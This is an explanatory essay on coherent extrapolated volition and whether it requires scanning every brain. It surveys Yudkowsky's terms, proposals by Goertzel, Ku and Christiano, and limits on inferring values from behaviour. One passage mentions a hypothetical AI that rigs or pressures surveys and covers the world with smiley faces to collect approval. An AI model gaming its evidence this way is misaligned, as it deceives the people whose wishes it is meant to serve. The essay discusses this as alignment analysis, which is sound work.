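# Whether Coherent Extrapolated Volition Requires Scanning Everyone's Brain

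## Coherent extrapolated volition and the question of scanning everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should try to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that such an AI should do what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were. The proposal concerns the AI's goal and leaves most of the method open, including how the AI would learn what goes on in billions of minds. One worry is that it would have to scan every human brain before doing anything else. If so, CEV looks infeasible, dangerous and illegitimate.

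### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and "decision" for his choice of box A.

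An *extrapolated volition* is what a person would want under improved conditions of this kind, rather than what they ask for now. People work out each other's volitions all the time. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has none. You bring lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they could see what was in the refrigerator. You need only a rough idea of your friend's tastes to make that guess.

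Harder questions require much more than a few facts. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and somebody wants his view on what the code of a safe superintelligence should look like. He would have to learn whole disciplines and answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks even a successful crash course would take years. Different possible future Freds would also write different code. Still, some of Fred's current wishes are relevant. He would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

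The extrapolation improves more than people's knowledge. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person who does not hate. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. The extrapolation should also follow people as they would develop together, since nobody grows up in isolation.

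### The vocabulary

Such extrapolations can fail in several ways, and Yudkowsky names three features that matter, though he admits the scheme is ad hoc. *Spread* is the extent to which an extrapolated volition is unpredictable or could come out in different ways. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can work out whether you will, your volition about bananas has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in a person who would turn down a banana if given one and complain indignantly if not. *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the volition to the person as he is now. It is short in Fred's case, because he would agree to take box B as soon as he heard where the diamond was, but it would be long if present-day Fred found the result incomprehensible.

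*Coherence* is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions without strong opposition. In Arbital's example, nearly all humans, after extrapolation, might want not to become raw material for paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore protect people from being made into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's account, a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. He also requires less consensus to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one.

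The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. In the standard proposal it consists of all living humans, so it includes Fred but not his dead great-grandmother. The *initial dynamic* is the first procedure for extrapolating volitions. "Dynamic" is Yudkowsky's word for whatever complicated process takes in knowledge about a person and produces an account of that person's volition. It is initial because its output may replace it. If Fred, on reflection, would not want his grudges to count, a revised procedure would leave them out. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI of this kind should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

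Arbital presents CEV as a target for people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals, rather than for anyone's first attempt. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky doubted that humans at their present level of intelligence should try to implement it at all. In 2025 and 2026, papers discuss and contest CEV as an ideal, but no project uses it as a specification.

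### The objection about reading everyone's brain

In a 2010 forum thread beneath a story about a villain who copies himself to dominate the count of volitions, one commenter raised a sharp version of the scanning worry, saying they had never understood how the AI could safely read everyone's brain. The reason for CEV is that an AI without human values is unsafe. But the commenter argued that the AI would have to scan everyone's brain to acquire those values, while it was still unsafe, and that nobody should trust it with that job.

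*SIAI CV critique* makes a related complaint about order in the Singularity Institute's plan. It says the institute holds that the AI needs no values while it develops, and objects that the known examples of intelligence in nature, human brains and natural selection, depend heavily on reinforcement learning (learning from reward). Without it, the critique argues, intelligence would be much less efficient and perhaps physically impossible. This argument from two natural examples to all possible AIs is weak. But if the AI does learn from reward, something already counts as a reward for it while it is still finding out what humans value, which makes the commenter's worry about the interval harder to dismiss.

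One reply in the thread was that the AI could begin with a prior, meaning a set of initial probabilities about what people want, and revise it gradually using the web, conversations and the psychology literature. At each point it would use its current best estimate to judge whether more information was worth gathering. A second reply was that CEV does not require simulating everyone on Earth. The AI would study how human decision-making works in general, idealise it by its own implicit standards, and only then apply the result to the world.

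The objector replied that if the outcome relies on everyone's preferences, the AI has to do something to find out what they are. Even an AI that merely interviewed people would be acting in the world before it had human values. The defender of the second reply distinguished finding the principles from applying them. Applying them would mean consulting individuals or at least responding to their situations, but finding them would not require looking into every mind, or even very many.

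That answer follows the 2004 essay less closely than it seems to, and the defender conceded that much of it went beyond the existing accounts of CEV. Yudkowsky defines coherence as agreement between many individual volitions, and how strongly each person holds a wish affects the result. The objector was therefore right that individuals are part of the calculation itself, not just its later application. But the AI may not need to meet each person, let alone scan them, because there may be other ways to estimate what somebody would want.

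### Three claims in one

The objection runs together three claims that can come apart:

- the brain claim: the AI must read brains, because nothing else would reveal what it needs to know
- the everyone claim: the AI must study every living person, because no smaller group would do
- the upfront claim: the AI must finish this work before it takes any other significant action in the world

"Reading everyone" has to mean studying everyone by any means, including conversation. If it meant scanning everyone, the claim that coherent extrapolated volition requires reading everyone would imply that it requires brain scans, and the two claims would not be separate.

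If only the brain claim is true, what people say and do reveals too little about what they value, so the AI would need detailed recordings of neurons. But human brains would all produce values in much the same way, so a few hundred volunteers would be enough. The work could go on for decades while the AI did useful jobs under narrow instructions from its makers.

Coherent extrapolated volition could require learning about everyone without requiring brain scans. This would be the case if people differ in ways that no sample captures but can describe what matters to them when asked patiently. The AI would then have to hold billions of conversations, and in the meantime it could act on provisional estimates as long as its actions were easy to reverse.

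The upfront claim can also be true by itself. Perhaps an AI that understood human values poorly would risk a catastrophe by taking any significant action, but could learn to understand them well from libraries and a modest number of interviews. It would have to finish learning about them before it did anything else, but it would not have to scan anybody or contact most people.

The people in the 2010 thread were disputing different claims. The suggestion that the AI could learn gradually from the web and from conversation goes against the brain claim and the upfront claim. The defender who wanted general principles of human decision-making denied the everyone claim but leaned towards the brain claim, expecting the principles to come from neuroscience. When the objector turned from scans to interviews, the objection no longer depended on the brain claim, only on the other two. A good reply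 to "the AI must scan brains" can therefore leave the objector's main concern unanswered.

The 2004 essay does not commit to the claim that CEV requires brain scans, since it allows the AI to work from either a full readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of their mind. The story of Steve may still leave the impression that a readout is necessary, because Yudkowsky peeks inside Fred's mind, which he notes humans cannot do, and looks back through its history to find the hatred. Arbital also says that only an analysis of human minds could give a complete list of the things people value as ends. But novelists and psychologists analyse minds without scanners, and whether that kind of analysis goes deep enough for CEV depends on how much the AI needs to know.

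### What would count as disruption

Much of the objection's force comes from imagining people's heads being opened, so it matters what exactly would be bad about the AI's inquiries. The obvious harm is *bodily risk*, since a device inside the skull can injure or kill. *Interference with daily life* is milder for each person, but it adds up. If everyone alive spent one day in a clinic, humanity would lose billions of days.

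The inquiry may also *change the views that the AI is trying to measure*. Asking Fred what rights a machine should have may lead him to form a new opinion. In the extreme case, the AI could discover what an educated Fred would want by educating him, but it could then no longer consult Fred as he was before. CEV avoids this in theory because the AI extrapolates a model of Fred rather than changing him. Finally, the inquiry may *expose private thoughts*, including those that a person does not admit even to himself, such as Fred's hatred of Steve.

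The means of learning about people run roughly from the least disruptive to the most:

| Means | What happens | Main disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records | The AI studies books, surveys, messages and other traces that people have already left | No bodily risk, but private messages can expose a great deal |
| Observation | The AI watches what people choose and do | Loss of privacy; people who know about it may act differently |
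| Conversation | The AI asks questions and puts cases to people | Takes up time and can shift the answers |
| Non-invasive imaging | A machine outside the skull measures brain activity | A visit to a scanner, little bodily risk, and some exposure of thoughts |
| Nanoscale scanning | Tiny devices, so far hypothetical, record the brain from inside without destroying it | Unknown bodily risk and very deep exposure |
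| Destructive scanning | Technicians preserve a brain, slice it and record its cells and their connections | The end of the person's biological life, and very deep exposure |

The table's order mostly follows bodily risk, and someone who cares more about privacy could reasonably rearrange it. Twenty years of private messages may reveal more about a person than an hour in an imaging machine. *Low-disruption learning* means learning from records, observation, conversation or harmless measurement, with little interference in people's lives. It covers the methods in the upper part of the table only when the AI uses them with restraint. Secret surveillance of a whole population would not qualify, even if it posed no bodily risk.

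*Full-population scanning* means recording every living person's brain in enough detail to model that person's mind. Of the methods in the table, only nanoscale and destructive scanning aim for that much detail. Destructive scanning of everyone would end the biological lives of the extrapolation base, the people whose wishes the AI is supposed to serve. A version of CEV that relied on scanning everyone and kept them alive would have to wait for nanoscale scanning, which does not exist.

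## What must be known about each person

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) by what goes on in people's minds, but his definition leaves open what evidence an AI may use to estimate it. The definition alone therefore doesn't require the AI to look inside anyone's mind. Similarly, a person's blood type is a fact about the surface of their red blood cells, and a doctor who wants to know it would normally take a sample, but could also read a donor card. If both parents have type O, the doctor can infer that their child almost certainly has it too.

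### The target and the evidence

Some notation makes the difference easier to see. Call the minds of the people in the extrapolation base m1, m2 and so on up to mN, where N is about eight billion. Let E be the extrapolation, which takes a mind and returns that person's extrapolated volition. Let A be the aggregation, which takes all these volitions and returns whatever they agree on. The target, V, is then

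V = A(E(m1), ..., E(mN))

The formula is a simplification because CEV extrapolates how people would develop together, so what E returns for Fred depends partly on other people's minds. E also returns a range of possible outcomes rather than a single wish, because a volition can have spread.

The AI does not know V, so it uses the data it has, D, to work out P(V | D), the probability of each possible V. D might include books, surveys, conversations and brain scans. The formula for V includes minds whether or not D includes brain scans. The AI would have reason to want a scan if the result could change what it ought to do and nothing easier to obtain would have the same effect.

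People can also make the opposite mistake and treat the evidence as the target. Yudkowsky mentions an AI trained to make humans smile, which might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A smile is good evidence that someone is pleased, as long as nobody is manufacturing smiles. Survey answers have the same weakness. An AI trying to collect favourable answers could rewrite the questions or pressure the respondents. An AI that aimed at V would gain nothing by this, because rigging the survey would make its estimate of V worse without changing V.

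June Ku's proposal starts from complete models of human brains. In a discussion of her *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), she accepted that a practical AI might make its best guess from "human-related data" instead of brain data, but she thought it important that the AI have an accurate concept of what it was approximating.

### How much detail Yudkowsky wanted

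Yudkowsky allowed the AI to work from an approximate model of a mind but did not say how approximate the model could be. He came closest in two answers to readers' questions at the end of the 2004 essay.

One reader asked whether CEV would treat present and past humans as a data set and extend the trends. Yudkowsky instead had in mind a model of each person's mind "in as much detail as necessary". In principle, he said, the AI is estimating what would happen if somebody upgraded your mind. They would insert new knowledge, have you think for a year, and see what you believed after another fifty years of growing up. The model has to be detailed enough for the AI to guess the result.

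Extrapolating a person's volition may take less detail than it seems to, and Yudkowsky suggested two reasons. First, most fine details might only add to the spread of possible outcomes. Suppose Fred slept badly last night, and his tiredness will affect a conversation that could lead him almost anywhere over fifty years of reflection. Even with a perfect record of his tiredness, the AI could predict very little about where he would end up. Second, other details might have predictable effects on Fred but not be shared by the rest of humanity. Fred may still love a particular tune however much he learns, but few people share that love, so it drops out when the AI looks for agreement.

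Yudkowsky said only that this "may be" so. Majority agreement may also not be enough, because a strong minority preference can counter a weak majority one. Suppose nearly everyone would mildly welcome a change, but some religious communities would find it unbearable. A model too crude to capture how strongly they would object could get the answer wrong for the whole population. The AI can therefore ignore unusual tastes more safely than unusual objections.

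Another reader asked how accurate and detailed the extrapolation had to be to work. Yudkowsky replied that the AI's target is the volition of a population, not of any one individual. He said he had described a detailed extrapolation of individual minds "because I am defining what I wish to approximate". This restates the distinction between V and the AI's estimate of it. He added that quantum uncertainty might leave no definite answer even in principle. For instance, he thought it practically impossible for an AI to predict that you would walk into a particular barbershop in five years.

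Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to *satisfice*, or choose something good enough across the range of possibilities instead of searching for the best. It would give civilisation emergency first aid and leave humanity to do its own work. If people wanted only a limited set of emergency measures, on which their possible volitions mostly agreed, the extrapolation would not have to be extremely detailed. Even very crude models of people, built from a tiny amount of information, might correctly predict some of what they would want.

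Yudkowsky was more explicit about where the evidence could come from in *Mirrors and Paintings*, a post of 23 August 2008. He wanted the AI's account of what is right to trace back to the state of human brains without passing through people's own guesses about their morals. Nanotechnology might scan the brains at the level of neurons without destroying them, or the AI might infer, with superhuman precision, what it needed from people's outward behaviour.

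The AI can still ask people questions under this rule, but it cannot treat their answers as the definition of what is right. Fred says that hatred never justifies killing, yet he plots to kill Steve. The AI can learn from both the statement and the plot, since Fred's mind caused both. If programmers instead built the AI's goal out of Fred's moral theory, the goal would lack whatever Fred had forgotten to mention.

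The discussion forum LessWrong reran the post *Mirrors and Paintings* with a short summary that described CEV as teaching a computer to look at human brains and deduce morality from them. The summary did not mention inference from behaviour, so someone who knew the idea only from this summary could easily conclude that CEV requires brain scanning.

A commenter in *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?*, who had worked in software testing, found the suggestion of a full brain scan hard to take seriously. The commenter doubted that anyone could become convinced that an AI had learned more about their wishes from a scan than they knew themselves. Fred can confirm the AI's conclusion himself when the distance is short, as with the two boxes, but not when it is long, and a more detailed scan would not help him confirm it. The commenter's doubt applies equally to conclusions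 that the AI draws from behaviour.

### Proposals that start from brains

Some proposals for giving an AI its goals do start with brains. They differ in how many brains they need and what they use them for.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered a simpler alternative to CEV in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010). He wants a "gobs", short for goal and belief set, for every member of the population. An optimisation program then searches for a single gobs that scores well on logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to people's actual gobs, and support from evidence. In the notation above, Goertzel keeps a version of A and drops most of E, since he starts from people's present goals and beliefs.

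His reasons for this were that he thought extrapolation too speculative to carry out and that he distrusted an AI that would overrule people in the name of what they really wanted. To illustrate the second worry, he rewrote the story of Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie. The AI discovers that Susie reminds Fred of his mother, infers that without this attraction Fred would be disgusted by the match, and concludes that marrying her is not part of his volition.

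Goertzel mentions scanning only at the end of his post. He expected that some version of his method could run on the whole human population once scientists understood the brain and could scan it non-invasively. But the method needs goals and beliefs, which can come from any source. He proposed to test it first on simple software agents whose goals and beliefs are written out as logical statements, which would require no brain scans. When a commenter, Tim Tyler, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before the scanners, Goertzel answered that a machine already inclined to please people might invent the scanners. Tyler replied that this assumed a solution to the problem they were trying to solve.

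Even if everyone's gobs were known exactly, people would still have to choose how to combine them. Goertzel lists several open settings, such as which kind of average to use and how to balance consistency against similarity. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he worried in 2012 that readers had taken aggregation to mean averaging, when he meant something closer to a creative blend of different outlooks.

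June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) requires much more data. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. For each brain, the AI looks for the decision procedure that best matches the brain's causal workings, explains its behaviour compactly and makes the person look as reasonable as possible. It then determines what the person's thoughts refer to, starting from sensations and building up to things in the world. Next it works out what the person would value if they decided better by their own standards. Finally it combines the results for all adults, a slightly narrower group than CEV's standard extrapolation base.

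Ku makes these assumptions to address the philosophy first. If the AI has every fact about every brain, anything still unclear about beliefs and values must be a conceptual problem. She wants to solve those problems precisely enough to write the answers as computer code. She compares the result to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run. Her complete brain models are therefore a simplifying assumption, like a frictionless surface in a physics problem, and she later allowed for other kinds of data.

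A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk questioned whether brains would be enough even in principle. A simple thermostat has a metal spring that opens or closes a switch. You cannot tell from the thermostat alone whether it is set up to warm the room or cool it, because the switch could be wired to a heater or an air conditioner. Human desires are also about things outside the head. Ku replied that people's thoughts refer to outside things because of how people reason about the causes of their sensations, and that this reasoning happens inside the brain. Her proposal gives the AI a model of the world as well as the brains, so the thermostat example does not refute it. The example does count against the idea that a scan alone would reveal what somebody wants.

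At the other extreme, Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) uses brain-imaging data from one person. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a goal by describing how to find out what is good, instead of listing good things. Christiano defines a mathematical model of the person as whatever best explains the data. He then imagines the model in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power, where the person can think for as long as it takes and bring in copies of other people to help. The AI's goal is whatever this process finally produces. Christiano presented this as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

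The scan makes the definition of the AI's goal precise. A commenter in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, the forum discussion of the proposal, explained that the AI does not have to run the simulation, only reason about what it would probably produce. Christiano hoped the AI would realise that it could watch people or ask them. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which can be defined in one line but is enormously hard to compute exactly.

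An objection in the same discussion shows that a definition can specify a person's goal without giving the AI usable evidence about it. If the programmers replaced the imaging data with a cryptographic hash, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, the definition would still pick out the same person and the same goal, because in principle a search through every possible data set would find the one that matches. But the AI could no longer learn anything about the person from the definition. The commenter pointed out that humans could still tell that torture was probably bad by this standard, while the AI could not work that out from the definition alone. The AI would have to learn about people from the world around it, and Christiano's hope depends on the AI recognizing that it should.

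*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to Christiano, proposes dropping the simulated thinkers and, like the defender in the 2010 thread, looking for the general principles of human decision-making. This would take a lot of neuroscience, but that is different from recording every person's brain.

### The order of arguments

The result of extrapolation may depend on the order in which a person hears arguments, and better evidence about minds does not settle this problem. Suppose Fred is undecided about whether people may keep animals for food, and the extrapolation takes him through ten arguments. If he hears a vivid account of animal suffering early on, he may dismiss most of what follows as excuses. If he first gets to know a family that depends on its herd, the same account may strike him as sentimental. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, which may not all lead Fred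 to the same view. A passing mood could also affect which view he reaches.

Goertzel thought there might be "many possible future-Freds", depending on what happened around Fred and on sometimes chaotic processes inside him. Anyone who wanted a single Fred would have to choose how to average them, and different averages could give different answers. Goertzel had seen a similar problem when he used probabilistic reasoning software to repair an inconsistent set of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very far from the original set, even though a consistent set lay close to it. He admitted that this was not quite the same as CEV. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, a commenter worried that if a person had to build their own surroundings from scratch, what became of them would depend too heavily on their first few choices.

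A brain scan cannot help much here. Suppose the AI knows Fred only roughly, and estimates that in 40 to 80 per cent of the possible orders he would end up against keeping animals. It then scans him perfectly, tries millions of orders on the resulting model, and finds that the figure is 60 per cent. The scan has made the estimate exact, but Fred's possible futures are as divided as before. His brain contains no fact about which order is right, unless he has a view on this.

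Moods are different because they are in the brain. A scan taken when Fred is most furious with Steve would capture his fury in perfect detail. Goertzel suggested that his method could be limited to the goals and beliefs people show when they are reflective, which would exclude anyone in a rage or a manic state. To know which of Fred's states are passing, the AI has to know what he is like at other times, and it might learn more about that from a year of ordinary conversations than from a single scan.

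The best reply to the objection is that people who learn about such effects can correct for them. An examiner who finds out that she marks more harshly before lunch can shuffle the scripts and mark them again. CEV allows for this, because Yudkowsky wants each volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", using only the parts of a person that the person would want used. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* likewise allows new arguments only if they are not "hacking my brain". If Fred learned that his verdict on animals depended on which argument came first, he might ask the AI to try many orders and trust only the conclusions that kept recurring.

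Ku's proposal includes a correction of this kind. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, she has the AI simulate every possible continuation of each person, because any particular set of circumstances "brings its own influences". The AI then gives more weight to continuations that are likely, decide well by the person's own standards and remain recognisably the same person. She thinks Christiano's proposal is more exposed to the problem. In the discussion of her 2021 talk, she argued that extrapolating a whole human being means extrapolating their biases too, and that the simulated thinkers might stagnate or go subtly mad in their strange surroundings.

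But a correction needs a standard, and the standard might itself depend on what Fred heard first. A commenter told Ku that one person's bias may be another person's taste. She answered that a change in someone's values is a distortion unless it comes from satisfying their own higher-order criteria, meaning their standards for what to value and how to decide. This works if Fred's criteria are reasonably stable. If they are not, the same problem arises for the criteria, and Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity and indeterminacy among the problems for any view that you should value what an ideal version of you would value. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own criterion, and he was content with any that gave people a good place to live.

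The reply reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Some of Fred's conclusions will probably stay the same under every reasonable order, and the AI can act on those. On the others, Yudkowsky would have CEV leave options open and wait for people to decide. If too little stayed the same, the right output would be that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense. That would be a serious failure for CEV, and scanning everyone would establish it more precisely but not fix it.

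### From emergency aid to the whole future

How well the AI has to know people depends on what it will use that knowledge for. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth. An AI that had read a few hundred books could be almost certain that people would want the asteroid deflected, and nothing it might find by scanning any one person's brain would change that. Yudkowsky guessed that the more obvious the need, the more likely people's volitions are to converge, at least when the extrapolation does not go too far.

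It also takes less knowledge to prevent something than to promote it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could understand. That estimate would be enough for him to have the AI stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not enough to have it fill people's lives with cheesecake.

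The AI needs to know more to set rules that everyone lives under. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would choose a small number of background rules, few enough for people to learn, and would not manage individual lives. One existing rule he would like to see changed is that people age, weaken and die. Before abolishing ageing, the AI would have to know how strongly some people would object and whether they would still object after long reflection. It would not have to know what each person would do with an extra two hundred years, because people could decide that later for themselves.

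CEV is most demanding when it shapes the long-term future. The initial dynamic has to specify its successor, and Yudkowsky writes that it must work well enough "to answer extremely complex questions". It might have to determine which rights no later majority can remove, or whether chimpanzees should become citizens. He suggested that a good statistical estimate of the population's volition, accurate to within a few percentage points, might be enough even for writing the successor. That seems optimistic, because people would have to change most before they could answer these questions, so the spread is likely to be large, and a mistake could bind everyone who came afterwards.

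More detail about brains would not always help with such questions, because some of the uncertainty would be spread that no scan can remove. The detail is also unnecessary where people can safely be left to decide for themselves later. The case for scanning is strongest when the AI has to act before people can decide and the answer already depends on something settled in their minds that their words and behaviour do not reveal. How often that happens depends on how much an AI could infer about people's values from what they say and do.

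## Inferring values from behaviour and from brains

An AI that knew what Fred would do in every situation he could face could still be wrong about what he values, because it would also have to know how well his actions serve his values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a version of this claim. Part of the difficulty remains even if the AI can read Fred's brain.

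### Planners and rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a person's goals from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a *reward function*, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns how to behave. In the inverse version, an observer starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Most methods assume that people act rationally apart from random slips, but people also make systematic errors, such as forgetting things or planning only a few steps ahead.

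Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide a person into two parts. The reward R is what the person values. The *planner* p is everything that turns values into actions, including skill, bias and error. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the behaviour π and has to find both the planner p and the reward R. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to work out the first one. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward it receives.

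The smallest case has one choice and two options. Fred always takes tea when he could have coffee, and at least three accounts fit:

| Account | Fred's reward for tea | Fred's reward for coffee | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

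An AI trying to please Fred should bring him tea on the first account and coffee on the second. On the third, it need not bring him anything. Watching him for longer doesn't show which account is right. If he walks an extra mile to buy tea, then on the second account he has perversely walked it for the drink he likes less, and on the third he has walked it out of habit. If he smiles over the cup, the smile is also behaviour, and each account can explain it.

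A bad guess could have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, which is how far an outcome falls short of the best one available. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. If the AI doesn't know how rational Fred is, it cannot rule out that this reward function is his.

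### Why simplicity does not settle it

The perverse account looks contrived, so the obvious response is to choose the simplest account that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Fred's behaviour is a million characters long. Any full account of his planner and reward also reproduces his behaviour, because running the planner on the reward generates it. So no account can be much shorter than a million characters. But turning the behaviour program into an account takes few extra characters. The habit account uses the program as the planner and sets all rewards to zero. The rational account gives a reward of 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the highest reward. The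 perverse account adds two minus signs to the rational account, one in the reward and one in the planner. If each change takes about a hundred characters, all three accounts are almost as short as an account can be.

The correct account is probably longer, because it has to record which parts of Fred's behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, people's offers for various goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of a buyer would have to separate how much of each offer came from wanting the item and how much came from the irrelevant number, which can't be determined from the offer alone.

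Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct account took a single character. But even without the conjecture, simplicity can't single out the correct account. However long that account is, putting a minus sign in front of both its planner and its reward produces another that is practically as short and predicts the same behaviour, but reverses every one of Fred's values.

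Some people defend simplicity as a guide to inferring values because goals make behaviour easier to describe. When two hockey teams change ends, a description that includes each team's goal needs only a small correction, whereas a list of the players' movements has to be rewritten. This is a good reason to expect an AI to find the concept of a goal useful. But it doesn't help the AI tell a goal from its opposite, because a team that was trying to lose, and was bad enough at it, would play the same way as a team trying to win.

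### Normative assumptions

To choose between the accounts, the AI needs a *normative assumption*, a premise about which parts of a person's behaviour or brain count as values and which count as error. One example is "People usually pick the drink they like better", which rules out both the perverse Fred and the Fred with a fixed habit. Nobody could establish this assumption just by watching people pick drinks, because checking it requires already knowing which drinks they like.

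People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree. Almost everybody would say that a social security number should not affect the price of chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. But they cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

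Armstrong and a reader disagreed about how many assumptions would be enough in the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument. The reader had picked up a knife in his kitchen that morning and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. The perverse account implies that he wanted to stab himself. He thought this one example was enough to discard that account, and that a reasonable collection of them would discard most of the other harmful ones. Armstrong replied that any particular account is easy to reject, but that a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the correct one. Somebody who kept adding examples until only the correct account was left would in effect be writing it by hand.

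They did not settle this, and each seems right about different cases. The assumption that people generally don't want to be stabbed is very safe, and an AI that only gave emergency aid might need few others. It is much harder to say whether Fred's grudge against Steve is a value or an error. CEV ranks what Fred would endorse on reflection above what he is about to do. That ranking is itself a normative assumption, which the programmers have to build into the initial dynamic because the AI could not find it by watching Fred.

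Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem either. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), any method of eliciting preferences embeds a theory of what is worth caring about. A survey about what people buy, for example, leaves out goods that they can only enjoy together. The paper recommends stating the theory openly.

### Inferring one value from another

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more hopeful about how much an AI could learn from behaviour. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin or seen the cousin run away from scorpions, but he is confident that the cousin does not want one in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health.

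Many values depend on others in this way. In his notation, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x1) + ... + Impact(o, xn)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and each Impact is how much the person believes o changes the expected value of some further outcome x. In his example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she values flu at −100 and believes that the vaccine reduces her risk from 10 per cent to 5. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 5, so the vaccination is worth 5 to her even if she gets nothing else out of it. An AI that knew her attitude to flu could predict that she would want the vaccine, and it could also infer her attitude from the vaccination.

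This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because de Font-Reaulx asks a different question, namely how an AI that has correctly inferred some of a person's values could work out the rest. To infer the first values, he makes the normative assumption that people act effectively to achieve what they want. The structure of the values could not replace this assumption. If every sign in the formula is reversed, Miriam gives flu a value of 100 and the vaccination a value of −5. These values still fit together, and a Miriam who had them but acted against them would still get vaccinated.

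If this assumption holds, de Font-Reaulx's argument greatly reduces what an AI would have to find out about each person. The AI could infer that people would object to an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy so much else that they value. The method works less well for things that people value for their own sake, since there may be nothing to infer those values from. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do for a smoker who would quit if he knew the risks. CEV would follow what the smoker would want if he knew them.

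### Limits that remain when people are rational

Economists have long estimated what people want by assuming that people are rational. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the economists' methods with those of AI researchers and find that the two fields independently developed very similar mathematics. The methods can help predict choices under conditions the data doesn't cover. For example, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and economists used the choices people made under that tax to estimate how they would respond to lower ones. But both fields face the same *identification problem*: more than one reward function can explain the same choices, even when the chooser is rational.

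Suppose Fred walks home through a park. On one account, he feels nothing about it. On another, he dreads going through the gate (a reward of −9) and enjoys the park a moment later (a reward of 10). If he values the next moment at nine tenths of the present one, the enjoyment is worth 9 to him at the gate and exactly cancels the dread. Both accounts predict the same walks. Their predictions differ only if the world changes, for instance if the city opens an entrance without a gate. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that unlimited data on a person's behaviour cannot rule out adjustments of this kind, even if the observer knows exactly how the person plans.

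CEV has to take into account how strongly people prefer things, which is also hard to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is about observing somebody who is still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that the learner does nearly as well as possible in the long run, the learner's behaviour generally reveals only the preferred action in each situation. You could tell from watching Fred choose tea that he prefers it, but not whether he likes coffee almost as much or can't stand it.

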